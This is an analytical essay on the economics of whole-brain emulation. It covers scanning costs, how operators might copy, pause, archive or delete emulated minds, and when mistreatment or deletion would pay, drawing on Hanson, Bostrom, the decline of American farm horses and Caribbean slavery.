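# Economic incentives and the treatment of emulated minds

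## What an emulation is and how its labour would differ from a person's

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Each running mind, called an emulation, would reproduce the workings of the original brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one from a human brain. An emulation could in principle do the person's job, and whoever controlled the computers would decide how long it worked, what its working life was like and whether it continued to exist. Economists and philosophers have argued about those decisions since the 1990s, largely over whether someone who ran emulations for profit would gain or lose money by hurting, neglecting or deleting them.

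The economist Robin Hanson assumed in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that engineers would learn to copy brains before they could write software as capable as a person, and asked how the copies would affect the labour market. He expected their numbers to grow explosively and wages to fall sharply, while total wealth rose. His later book *The Age of Em* (2016; "em" is his word for an emulation) applies the same premise to a whole society, including its love lives and religion. In his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who has written on the ethics of emulation, found the book hard to classify and thought most readers would disagree with large parts of it. Chapter 11 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers what he called multipolar scenarios, in which many competing parties hold advanced machine intelligence and none dominates.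 He compared workers in such an economy with horses after cars arrived, and asked what would happen to emulations whose owners could copy and end them at will.

Much of Hanson's analysis depends on his starting assumption, because few people would have a commercial reason to run an emulation if ordinary software could do the same work for less.

### Scan, model, run

The publisher's press release *Can software suffer?* (Cision) quotes Sandberg's outline of brain emulation, which involves scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, building a software model of its physiology, and running the model on suitable hardware.

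Scanning at this level of detail destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) puts the cost of reconstructing each neuron at roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome. At $100 per neuron, scanning a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a larval fish.

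The modelling step has to supply what the map leaves out. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of the cells. Researchers recover some of these from recordings of living brains and guess the rest. One well-known fly model gave every neuron the same settings and scaled every connection by a single number that its makers found by trial and error. Hanson is optimistic because he thinks the modeller needs to understand only small units (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) and not how the whole brain is organised, much as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works. How small the units must be is an open question. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial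 cells, hormones and individual molecules among the things that may matter.

Running the model means repeatedly computing each unit's next state from its present one and connecting the result to a real or virtual body. Hanson thought a mind without any such connection would probably go mad, though very crude eyes and fingers might be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics. For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 10^14 operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single current graphics chip can calculate that fast but holds at most 288 gigabytes, so memory and the links between chips now limit emulation at mammalian scale more than processing speed does.

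So far, complete wiring maps exist only for the nervous systems of small animals. In 2026, two teams published maps of an adult fruit fly's brain and connected nerve cord. The first, led from Harvard and Princeton, was published on 8 June, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. The second, of a male fly, followed in September. It covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). In November, 许 (2026) reported in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* on an American model that connects such a map to a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running down from its brain fired in patterns like those of living flies. Maps of mammal brains are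 far less complete. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain in the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues is a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. In a human sample of similar size, people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. A supercomputer has run a detailed simulation of an entire mouse cortex at rest, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, but the institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades off.

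Imitating behaviour well is weaker evidence of progress towards emulation than it looks. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that matches the original's outputs through the same internal causes, whereas a "simulation" need only match the outputs. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could copy the writer's style, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions.

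A dispute over flies in March 2026 concerned the same distinction. Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and drove a virtual body. About two weeks later, a group at the University of Washington showed that a network built on a worm's connectome could also be trained to make a fly's body walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A convincing walk is therefore weak evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 survey, agreed that Eon's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

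### Five things an operator could do

An employer who hires a person gets one worker for part of one lifetime, after about twenty years of upbringing that other people paid for. An emulation's operator (whoever controls the computers on which it runs) could copy it, pause it, restore it from a saved state, change its speed and erase it, none of which an employer can do with a person.

Copying does most of the economic work. In Hanson's account, a technician reads out the state of one brain and writes it into new hardware, which leaves two identical minds that diverge as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood and no training, so the supply of a given kind of worker could grow as fast as factories turned out hardware and somebody paid for it. Scanning and training become a fixed cost, like the cost of writing a program. Suppose an operator spends *F* on scanning and training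 one lawyer, then runs *N* copies for *h* hours each, at a running cost (hardware, power and upkeep) of *c* an hour. An hour of legal work then costs

*c* + *F*/(*N* × *h*).

If *F* were $1 billion and *h* were 50,000 hours, both invented figures, the fixed cost would add $20,000 to each hour of work with one copy and two cents with a million copies. Hanson uses this reasoning to predict that if scanning is very expensive compared with copying, billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job.

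Pausing matters most between jobs. A person out of work still needs food and housing, but an operator can stop an idle emulation and pay only to store its snapshot, the saved state from which it can restart. Archiving here means stopping an emulation while keeping its snapshot, as opposed to deleting it. No time passes for the emulation while it is stopped. How much the operator saves depends on the hardware. If memory is the expensive part, as the mouse estimates suggest it could be, pausing saves little until the emulation is moved from working memory to cheaper storage.

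An operator can also use snapshots to recover when a machine fails or a job goes badly. The emulation restarts from its last saved state and loses only what has happened since. Hanson suggests that some people would think of this as not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. He also allows that an emulated mind might wear out, going mad or losing the ability to learn after hundreds or thousands of years of experience. An operator would then invest in a snapshot from before that age and start fresh copies from it. An operator could also try one treatment after another on the same mind from exactly the same starting point. Hanson mentions drugs and even torture as methods somebody might test in this way, and says he does not advocate it.

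An emulation's speed would depend on its hardware. Hanson gives the example of a worker about seven millimetres tall whose brain runs about 260 times faster than a person's on 16 watts. Such a worker would live through more than eight months in a calendar day, and if minds wear out after a few hundred years of experience, it would reach that point in a year or two. Hanson doubted that very high speeds would be profitable at first, because colleagues and machinery would still work at human speed.

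Erasure has no real counterpart in employment, because a dismissed worker goes on living, while an emulation stops running if nobody pays to run it. Hanson imagines a copy that is made for a risky venture, runs out of money and has to be "evicted" from its brain and body. The significance of the eviction depends on what is left afterwards. The operator may have archived the copy, deleted it but kept an older snapshot, or deleted every saved state. Thousands of other copies that share nearly all of its memories may also still be running.

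### Who holds the controls

Four kinds of party could be the operator, and their accounts look quite different.

An owner holds the snapshot as property, keeps whatever the emulation earns above its running cost, and bears the loss if it breaks down. Someone who steals a snapshot is in much the same position, except that he paid nothing for the training and has to hide. Hanson thought that if pirates stole even one copy of an emulation, millions of copies might end up "tortured into working as slaves".

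An employer buys hours of work from an emulation that owns itself or belongs to someone else. The employer wants output while the contract runs, and damage that shows up a year later falls on another party unless the contract covers it. A hosting firm sells computing time and collects the same fee whether the emulation is happy, miserable or useless. It therefore has a reason to keep an emulation running while the fees are coming in and to switch it off when they stop.

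The emulation may also be its own operator. Unlike any outside operator, it then feels the effects of its own decisions, but it may not be free to spend as it likes. Hanson expects many copies to start with a loan for the brain and body they run on, which gives a lender a claim on their wages. If the emulation copies itself and keeps control of the copies' hardware, it becomes an outside operator of minds that began identical to its own and are becoming less like it.

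Several of these parties can have power over one emulation at the same time. An emulation that owns its snapshot may rent hardware from a hosting firm and work for an employer for pay. The employer then has the most control over its daily life, and the hosting firm decides whether it keeps running.

### Three ways to be badly treated

This report also distinguishes three outcomes for emulations. Inflicted suffering is pain or distress that an operator causes on purpose, to get more work out of an emulation or to change its character. Neglect is failing to provide something the emulation needs and the operator would have to pay for, such as rest, company, a tolerable virtual room or the repair of a fault. Deletion is ending the emulation without keeping a snapshot.

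An incentive for or against inflicting pain, neglect or deletion need not carry over to the other two. Inflicting pain takes some effort and is profitable only if the extra output is worth more than that effort. Neglect saves money from the start until output suffers, and Hanson's remark about crude eyes and fingers suggests that the necessary minimum could be very low for some trades. Deletion saves storage costs and has little to do with how the emulation felt while it was running. If an owner finds that contented workers get more done, that is a good reason to keep them content while they work, but not a reason to keep them once the order is finished. A hosting firm gains nothing from anyone's pain but may be the quickest to delete an emulation whose account is in arrears.

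In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". Such an emulation may never do useful work, so an operator who cared only about profit would neglect or delete it and try again with a better scan.

### Whether there is anyone to harm

Calling any of this harm to the emulation assumes that it has moral status, meaning interests that count morally for their own sake. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) recommended assuming that an emulation may have whatever mental properties the original brain had, and treating it accordingly. This precaution does not depend on a theory of consciousness. Sandberg told Gizmodo that it was difficult to know at this point whether software could suffer, but he told Live Science that a human emulation that is suffering "is as bad as a human suffering".

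Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thinks emulations would not be conscious. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he asks why "mere simulations" would be, though he says that if they are, their lives will be hard and perhaps hellish. At Econlib (2016) he argued that if software reproduces thoughts and feelings without having any, claims about its welfare are nonsense, and giving up human welfare for its sake is worse than nonsense. In a comment on another of Caplan's Econlib posts (2016), a reader named Dan Hill asked why a copy should be a perfect substitute for a human mind and yet conveniently lack consciousness. Hill's objection is strongest for an emulation in the strict sense, whose internal causes match those in the brain. Caplan's doubt is much easier to share when a program only imitates somebody's diary.

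Hanson leaves open whether emulations feel anything. He writes that an emulation "must act just as if it feels", because it must act like the original brain. Caplan complains at Econlib (2016) that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". The complaint is fair as a point about whether the resulting world would be good, because adding up the welfare of a trillion emulations requires deciding whether they have any.

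Hanson's answer is enough, though, to predict what operators would do. An operator's profit on an hour of work is the value of the output, minus the running cost, minus whatever the operator spends on treating the emulation well or badly. Treatment affects the value of the output only by changing how the emulation behaves. Part of what makes it an emulation is that it behaves as the person whose brain was the model would. If that person would slow down when exhausted, work harder for a bonus or quietly sabotage a cruel boss, so would the emulation. The operator's profit therefore doesn't depend on whether the emulation feels anything. Caplan argues in this way too. He denies that emulations would be conscious, but still presses Hanson on why their makers would not drive them with threats of hunger and pain, in a passage that Hanson quotes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*.

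If Sandberg's precaution is right, an operator who profits from running a million copies in misery may be wronging a million people, whereas on Caplan's view the operator is only running software. Whichever view is right, the operator could lose money if customers, staff and voters act on a belief that emulations feel, and Hanson expects many people to hold that belief.

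## When an emulation costs more to run than it earns

When an emulation earns less than it costs to run, treating it more kindly or more harshly helps its operator only if that closes the gap. If nothing does, the operator has to decide whether to keep the emulation. In the "Of horses and men" section of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares such workers with horses. Carriages and ploughs at first made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. By his figures, the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of the surplus animals to meatpackers, who made them into dog food, glue and leather.

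Bostrom was writing there about people whose wages fall below what they need to live on. Applying the comparison to emulations is an extension of his argument. Hanson came close to it in 2008, without the horses, in a forecast that he repeats in *Ems Like Alters?*. He expected employers to make millions of cheap copies of each expensively trained emulation, and to evict them "when their training becomes obsolete". Spelled out for emulations, the horse argument has four premises:

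1. The operator runs an emulation only for what it earns.
2. Something else comes to do its job for less than its running cost.
3. No other job would cover that cost, and nobody else will pay to keep the emulation.
4. Keeping a snapshot costs the operator more than the chance of needing it again is worth.

An operator who cares only about profit will therefore delete the emulation, or archive it if storage is cheap enough.

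In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, predicting that people would lose their place in production much as horses had lost theirs to tractors. Many economists resist the comparison because machines have usually raised the value of the work they could not do. Tyler Cowen expects that smart machines will always complement somebody's labour, though not necessarily that of the people they complement now. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, think AI could reduce the value of expertise that many people hold while raising the value of what a few know. They also think it could let more people with suitable training and tools work in law, health care and the skilled trades, and they expect both effects to some extent.

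Economists can also appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything can gain by trading. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that covers the worker's upkeep. A horse in 1930 had a comparative advantage at some task, but that work could still earn less than the cost of its hay. An emulation's work could likewise earn less than the emulation costs to run.

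### What happened to the horses

Bostrom's two numbers need some correction. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the tractor in American farming, put the peak at 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918. Horses alone peaked at 21.4 million in 1915, according to the online history *1938* (2013). The animals also remained on farms longer than Bostrom's figures imply. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives 6.15 million horses and mules on farms in 1952 and 3.35 million in 1958. Numbers fell by 44 per cent between 1920 and 1940, by 46 per cent in the 1940s, and by 57 per cent in the next eight years.

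For the first twenty years, farmers got rid of horses mainly by not breeding them. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of raising a colt. They are tempted to call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which economists use for investment in general. When it is below one, a farmer who needs a horse does better to buy a grown one than to raise a colt. They estimate that a lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio cut the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9 per cent. Breeders reacted quickly, and in six important breeding states the number of registered studs in the mid-1920s was typically less than a third of what it had been ten years before.

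In 1931, the Department of Agriculture estimated that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to keep numbers steady. That shortfall of 650,000 a year was larger than the average annual decline between 1920 and 1940, which was under 600,000. On this rough count, the shortfall in births was enough to explain the whole decline before the war, without any extra killing. The average age of the surviving animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

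Slaughter became important later. In 1940, federally inspected plants killed 18,700 horses and mules for animal food, which Csorba puts at 6 per cent of the number that disappeared from farms that year. That share averaged about 40 per cent from 1948 to 1958, and the number killed each year peaked at 357,000 in 1952. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million animals killed for pet food and the like between 1940 and 1958, while the number on farms fell by 11.4 million.

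Csorba's "disappeared" is the net fall in the number of horses from one year to the next, so it leaves out deaths that were offset by new colts. Pet food therefore accounted for less than 40 per cent of horse deaths, although other buyers killed horses too. Neglect leaves fewer records than slaughter, and these tables don't show how widespread it was.

The number of city horses fell much faster. About 2.13 million horses lived outside farms in 1920 and only 380,000 in 1925, according to figures that Olmstead and Rhode cite. Old age alone cannot explain such a fast decline, so owners must have killed or sold many of them. Some displaced horses were put to work elsewhere. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of a horse there had already halved since 1920, partly because northern farms and cities were getting rid of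 theirs. Records from the time indicate that Caterpillar's dealers in California took horses in part exchange for tractors and shipped them to the South.

The machines also took over one task at a time. Early tractors could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops until the Farmall came out in 1924. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules. By 1956, farmers were using the remaining animals mostly for light implements such as planters and cultivators, and two-thirds of the farms that still worked them did so on fewer than ten days a year. Many farmers were evidently willing to feed an animal all year for a week or so of work. In 1999, the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all of them kept for recreation by people willing to pay for it.

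The decline in horses was therefore gentler than Bostrom's summary suggests, but a decline in emulations may not be. A farmer who wanted fewer horses could stop breeding them and wait for the existing ones to die. An emulation on well-maintained hardware does not die of old age, unless Hanson is right that minds wear out after some hundreds of years of experience. An operator who wants fewer emulations therefore has to stop running some of them, because ending copying only keeps the number from growing.

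The speed of copying does help in one respect, because an operator can stop making copies the day the price of their work drops. There need be no backlog of unwanted young workers, as there was with horses. Raising a horse to working age took about four years, according to a circular from the Missouri Agricultural Experiment Station, and farmers usually noticed a glut a year or two late, so the number of working horses kept rising after breeding began to fall.

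### Sixty cents an hour against forty

Suppose an emulation costs $0.60 an hour to run and a rival system does the same job for $0.40. Customers will pay no more than $0.40 for an hour of the emulation's work, so if it works around the clock, its operator loses $0.20 an hour, or $1,752 a year. These figures are invented, but a gap of a third is not extreme. Csorba cites a study of southern farms in 1943 in which a tractor cost up to half less per acre to operate than a mule.

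A horse's owner had some room to compete by lowering the animal's price. Feed could get cheaper too, because every team that a tractor replaced left more hay for the rest. Olmstead and Rhode think these adjustments explain why so many studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. But an emulation's operator can write the snapshot down to zero and still lose 20 cents an hour, because running the emulation costs more than its work earns. The rival's success is also unlikely to make hardware cheaper. Tractors didn't use hay, but if the rival is another program, it may well run on the same chips as the emulation and drive up their price.

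Running an emulation at a loss could still make sense for a short time if the operator expects the price of its work to recover or has a contract to finish. Farmers and factory owners often keep operating through a bad year because stopping and restarting is expensive. An emulation restarts from its snapshot with its skills intact, so its operator has less reason to keep it running through a bad year.

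Slowing the emulation down is a more interesting option, because its costs do not all fall with its speed. Let *m* be the hourly cost of holding the emulation in working memory and *p* the hourly cost of processing at normal speed, so that *m* + *p* = $0.60. At speed *s*, where 1 is normal, it does *s* hours' worth of work in each hour on the clock. If processing cost rises in proportion to speed, and customers do not mind when the work arrives, the operator's result per clock hour is

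*s* × ($0.40 − *p*) − *m*.

Suppose an emulation earns 40 cents an hour at normal speed. If processing costs 50 cents an hour and memory 10, slowing the emulation to a tenth of normal speed cuts the loss from 20 cents an hour to 11. Slowing it further can never cut the loss below 10 cents, because the emulation needs the same amount of memory at any speed. If memory costs 35 cents and processing 25, slowing to a tenth of normal speed raises the loss from 20 cents an hour to more than 33. The operator should speed the emulation up instead. At three times normal speed, it earns $1.20 per clock hour and costs $1.10, for a profit of 10 cents.

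The assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed is doubtful for both very fast and very slow emulations. Very fast hardware may cost more per step, and colleagues working at human speed may have no use for the extra output. Hanson pointed out that large, slow bodies could run much cooler by using reversible computers, which waste less energy when they run slowly. A slow emulation would then cost less than the formula gives, though the cost of its memory would still set a minimum.

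Archiving removes the emulation from working memory entirely. Hanson assumed in 1994 that a brain model needs 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. Amazon opened its cheapest archive service in 2019 at about a dollar per terabyte a month. At that rate, storing the emulation costs $125 a month, or 17 cents an hour, which is almost as much as the operator loses by keeping it at work. Hanson's figure may also be too low, since scaling Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for a mouse brain to the number of neurons in a human brain gives more than a thousand terabytes.

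This comparison overstates the relative cost of archiving, though, because it uses today's storage price but a running cost far below what is possible today. If the whole 60 cents an hour went on working memory that lasts five years, the operator could pay at most about 21 cents a gigabyte, and working memory now costs many times that. If an emulation could be run for 60 cents an hour, archive storage would probably be much cheaper too. At a twentieth of Amazon's price, storing the snapshot would cost $75 a year, or less than a cent an hour.

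The operator's choices then look like this, taking the case in which processing costs 50 cents an hour and memory 10:

| Choice | Earns per hour | Costs per hour | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at normal speed | $0.40 | $0.60 | −$1,752 |
| Run at a tenth of normal speed | $0.04 | $0.15 | −$964 |
| Archive at Amazon's 2019 price | nothing | $0.17 | −$1,500 |
| Archive at a twentieth of that price | nothing | under $0.01 | −$75 |
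| Delete | nothing | nothing | $0 |

Deletion is always the cheapest option in the table, but it rules out using the emulation again. Storing the snapshot for twenty years at $75 a year costs $1,500, ignoring interest. If an equally useful worker would cost $1 million to scan and train, keeping the snapshot is worthwhile if the chance of needing it exceeds 0.15 per cent. At Amazon's price, the chance has to exceed 3 per cent.

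A new snapshot is worth less if the operator already holds a slightly older one of the same mind, because it saves only the cost of repeating the training since the last save. If repeating that training would cost $1,000, spending $1,500 to preserve the new snapshot loses money, even if the operator is certain to need the worker again. An operator with thousands of similar copies that cost more to run than they earn would therefore tend to archive one and delete the rest.

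### Where the comparison with horses fails

Olmstead and Rhode note that a farmer has to feed horses whether or not they work. A mature horse ate about three acres' worth of crops a year, so it would have been absurd to keep one idle for ten years in case tractors failed. An archived emulation needs only storage, which is the best reason to expect operators to treat unprofitable emulations better than the meatpackers' suppliers treated horses.

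Cheap storage offers an emulation limited protection, because it gives the operator a reason to keep the snapshot but not to restart it. A snapshot can also be lost by accident. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in a year, a single copy lasts a hundred years on average. If the operator keeps two copies in separate places and replaces either one when it fails, both will fail in the same year once every ten thousand years on average. With three copies, all of them will fail in the same year once every million years.

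Any fixed number of copies will still fail together eventually. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) showed that a stored mind has some chance of surviving forever if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of time. Suppose the chance of losing one copy in a year is *μ* and the operator keeps *c* × ln *t* copies in year *t*. The chance of losing them all that year is *μ* raised to the power *c* × ln *t*, which equals 1/*t* raised to the power *c* × ln(1/*μ*). If this second exponent is greater than one, the yearly risks add up to a finite total and indefinite survival is possible. Logarithmic growth is slow, so the extra storage is cheap, but somebody has to keep paying for it and checking the copies long after the original operator has lost interest.

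Unlike a horse, an emulation that owns itself could save money for when its work no longer covers its running costs. Running it for one more year at 60 cents an hour would cost $5,256, enough to pay for seventy years in the archive at $75 a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a fund of $1,500 would cover the archive bill indefinitely. Hanson expected interest rates to rise as emulations sped up and the economy grew faster. Higher rates would shrink the fund needed and reward savers who can wait a long time, as an archived emulation can.

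An emulation can cover its running costs from savings only if it once had something to save. A reader of *Ems Like Alters?* replied to Hanson that the outcome is extremely sensitive to how property rights are allocated. Emulations that own the rights to their own brain model collect the income from whatever is scarce and valuable about it. They accumulate no savings if someone else owns those rights, or if wages never rise much above running cost.

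The widow or children of the person who was scanned might instead pay the $75 a year to keep a snapshot, and may well do so if they believe that it is him. Keeping a million copies would cost them $75 million a year, so they would probably pay for only one. Other copies of the same mind have more reason to help, because any of them might be the next to lose its job. They could run a shared archive as a kind of insurance.

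Hanson doubts that people will be very troubled by the loss of a copy. In *Ems Like Alters?* he observes that clinicians have long treated patients with multiple personalities by getting rid of the alternate ones as quickly as possible, and that the public has accepted this. He thinks this is because alternate personalities are easy to create and contribute little, and writes that "when life is cheap, death is cheap as well." The comparison with emulations is weak. An alternate personality shares a brain with the patient, and a therapist who merges the two need not believe that anyone has died. An emulation that has its own computer, job and savings looks much more like a separate person, so its owner would need a stronger justification for deleting it.

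The risk of theft favours deleting an emulation more strongly than it favoured killing a horse. Hanson worried that pirates who stole one copy could make millions. Suppose an operator would have to pay $1 million in compensation if thieves got hold of a snapshot, and thinks the chance of this is one in a thousand each year. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, more than thirteen times the cheap storage bill. Backups protect against accidents but increase the risk of theft, because each one is another copy to steal. Hanson thought emulations might prefer bodies with "skulls" that self-destruct when someone breaks in, so an emulation and its operator could sometimes agree that no copy is better than a stolen one. The law would determine whether the operator had to pay compensation, or had a duty to keep the mind running.

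An operator who faces no liability has little reason to spend money on guarding an obsolete snapshot, because thieves who run it do not compete much with a business that has already moved to something cheaper. The operator might even sell the snapshot. A buyer might give the emulation a few more years of work, as dealers did for unwanted horses they shipped south, or might use it for purposes to which no emulation would have agreed. The seller could learn very little from the price about which use the buyer intended.

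### The cheaper rival that Hanson named

Hanson's 1994 article names a possible rival to emulations, human-level AI, which it says may one day become available "at competitive hardware costs". At that point, it says, "the upload era would have ended". It says the era could also end if engineers learned enough about the brain to split off "partials", pieces of a mind that do part of what the whole one did. If an operator could meet the 40-cent price by leaving out whatever the job did not use, a piece of the emulation would replace the whole.

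Hanson expected ordinary AI to take a long time to reach human abilities. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he described asking AI experts how far their own fields had come. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration, and he calculated that the rest would take two to four centuries. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he adds an argument about hardware. Computers keep getting better while human minds are stuck in brains that hardly improve, so software might quickly overtake people in most jobs. Once emulations exist, human minds can run on the same computers, and ordinary software loses that advantage.

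The hardware argument is a good reason to expect emulations to hold some jobs for which people in biological bodies would be too slow or expensive. But it doesn't settle whether emulations would be cheaper than special-purpose software. When both run on the same chips, the cost of a job depends on how much computing each needs, and an emulation has to simulate a whole brain even to translate invoices, while special-purpose software can leave out whatever the job doesn't require. Much therefore depends on Hanson's premise that emulations come first.

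It now looks doubtful that emulations will arrive before other capable AI. Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, discusses a short story set after 2073 in which emulated brains drive vehicles, write reports and translate languages. Belkin points out that this makes sense only if emulations are more capable or cheaper to run than the other AI of the time. About 25 years ago, he writes, a sensible futurist would have bet against seeing either technology in his lifetime. Machine learning has since produced digital intelligence, while brain measurement has not. Programs that aren't based on brain scans already write reports and translate.

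Hanson's example suggests the same. In 1994, he imagined copying a contract lawyer. He remarked in a footnote that the computers of the day might already be good enough for a slow AI that has little to do with the physical world, "say an A.I. contract lawyer". In April 2026, Autor and Thompson considered how AI might change the value of expertise, and their examples included law and software development.

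Emulation has also made progress, but it started much further behind. The male fly's wiring map of September 2026 covers about one neuron for every half a million in a human brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects the first emulations of simple animals such as flies and fish larvae within years, and estimates that a few hundred people worldwide are working on the problem. Better AI could speed this up by tracing neurons with fewer mistakes, but by the time emulations can work, AI might already be doing their jobs.

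AI may not do every job more cheaply than an emulation could. Tractors could plough years before they could cultivate, and a brain model may remain the better tool for some work, perhaps work that depends on being a particular person. But Hanson's argument relied on a long period in which human-level work required a human mind, and the evidence of 2026 makes such a period less likely than it seemed when he expected AI to take centuries.

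The effect on emulations depends on whether AI or emulation comes first. If AI is cheaper than emulations from the start, no operator will make millions of copies for their wages, so there will be no large workforce to dismiss. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, presents a strong version of this, in which emulations become obsolete before they are possible. People might still make some for research, or to continue a dying person's life. Those emulations would be more like the recreational horses of 1999 than the plough teams of 1918. Their survival would depend on a sponsor's affection, curiosity or money, and not on the price of legal work.

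If emulations come first and AI catches up later, far more emulations are at risk. By then, operators would have filled whole trades with copies of a few successful minds, so an AI program that undercut one copy would undercut every copy in that trade at once. Tractors took forty years to replace horses, because tractors improved slowly and farmers switched one farm at a time. An operator could replace a million emulations with a new program about as fast as it could rent the hardware. Hanson's estimate of AI progress made this order of events the likely one, with AI centuries away from catching up. The evidence since then points more towards fewer emulations being made than towards more being discarded.

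In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson argues that anyone who wants the distant future to contain more things like typical humans should prefer emulations to appear before ordinary software has displaced most people from their jobs. The habits and institutions of an economy full of human minds might then last after those minds had stopped being competitive. A reader asked in reply what lasting influence horses had had on transport. The question is awkward for Hanson because the order of events that he thinks would preserve more of humanity's influence would also leave operators with the most emulations to switch off.

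## How cheap copies weaken the owner's reason to protect each mind

An emulation that earns more than it costs to run is a valuable asset, and owners usually look after valuable assets. People once used the same reasoning to offer reassurance about slavery. A master who had paid a large sum for a worker would lose that money if the worker died, so he had a reason to feed, house and nurse the people he owned even if he cared nothing for them.

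Owners have more reason to maintain an asset when it is expensive to replace, which is why a builder maintains a crane but throws away a worn paintbrush. Brinkley (1999), reviewing Mancini's *One Dies, Get Another* (1996), a history of the renting out of prisoners in the American South, writes that if an asset costs nothing to replace, money spent on maintaining it only lowers profits. Copying would make a trained mind cheap to replace, so its owner would have little financial reason to protect it.

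### The price below which harshness pays

Replacement cost is what an operator must spend to get an equally useful worker after ruining or losing the present one. A small model shows how it affects treatment. The numbers are invented, in thousands of dollars, and serve only as an illustration. Suppose an owner picks the treatment with the highest value of

*y* − *hP*,

where *y* is the worker's yearly output, *h* is the chance of ruining the worker in a year, and *P* is the replacement cost. Under gentle treatment the worker produces 100 a year and has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down. Under harsh treatment the worker produces 120, with a 10 per cent chance of breaking down. Harshness therefore gains 20 a year in output and adds 8 percentage points of risk. It pays only if 0.08 × *P* is less than 20, which means a replacement cost below 250.

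| Replacement cost | Gentle treatment yields | Harsh treatment yields |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90 | 70 |
| 250 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 119.5 |

The same calculation applies to neglect, because an owner who saves 20 a year by cutting out rest and medical care gains as much as one who forces a mind to do 20 more worth of work.

For a human worker, *P* includes somebody's childhood and training, but the operator of an emulation has already paid for both. The lawyer in the earlier example cost $1 billion to scan and train and runs as a million copies. If one copy goes mad under the strain, the operator restarts the snapshot without spending the billion again. The operator would guard the snapshot with backups and locks, because losing every saved version would cost a billion dollars, but this gives a particular copy almost no protection.

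In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that through most of history slaves came mainly from war, and their numbers usually dwindled until the next war replenished them. Somebody had to capture each person and bring them to the work. With emulations, he points out, one productive enslaved mind would be enough, because its copies "could fill a whole slave sector" if the law allowed it. A reader of the post adds that an operator could bring up one emulation under constant punishment and then copy it, spreading the cost of that upbringing over all the copies.

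Hanson also mentions that working slaves to death provoked more revolts, a drawback for owners that the model leaves out. Copying might reduce the risk of revolt too. A worker restarted from an old snapshot doesn't remember what happened to its predecessor, though other copies running at the time might.

### Sugar estates before and after 1807

The British sugar colonies in the Caribbean come fairly close to a test of the model. Planters there relied on slave ships to maintain their workforce until Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. After that, they could no longer buy replacements from Africa.

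In 1751 a planter in Antigua told John Newton, a slave ship captain who later campaigned against the trade, that someone had calculated it was cheaper to replace slaves who died of overwork than to treat slaves well. Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy* recounts this conversation and reports that one in three newly imported slaves died within three years. The calculation reached Newton secondhand, but planters did make similar ones. *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834* (Morgan, 2006) reports that they compared the cost of buying adult and adolescent Africans with the cost of rearing children, and preferred to buy. But that comparison concerned births, and an owner who finds children too expensive to raise may still want to keep adults alive.

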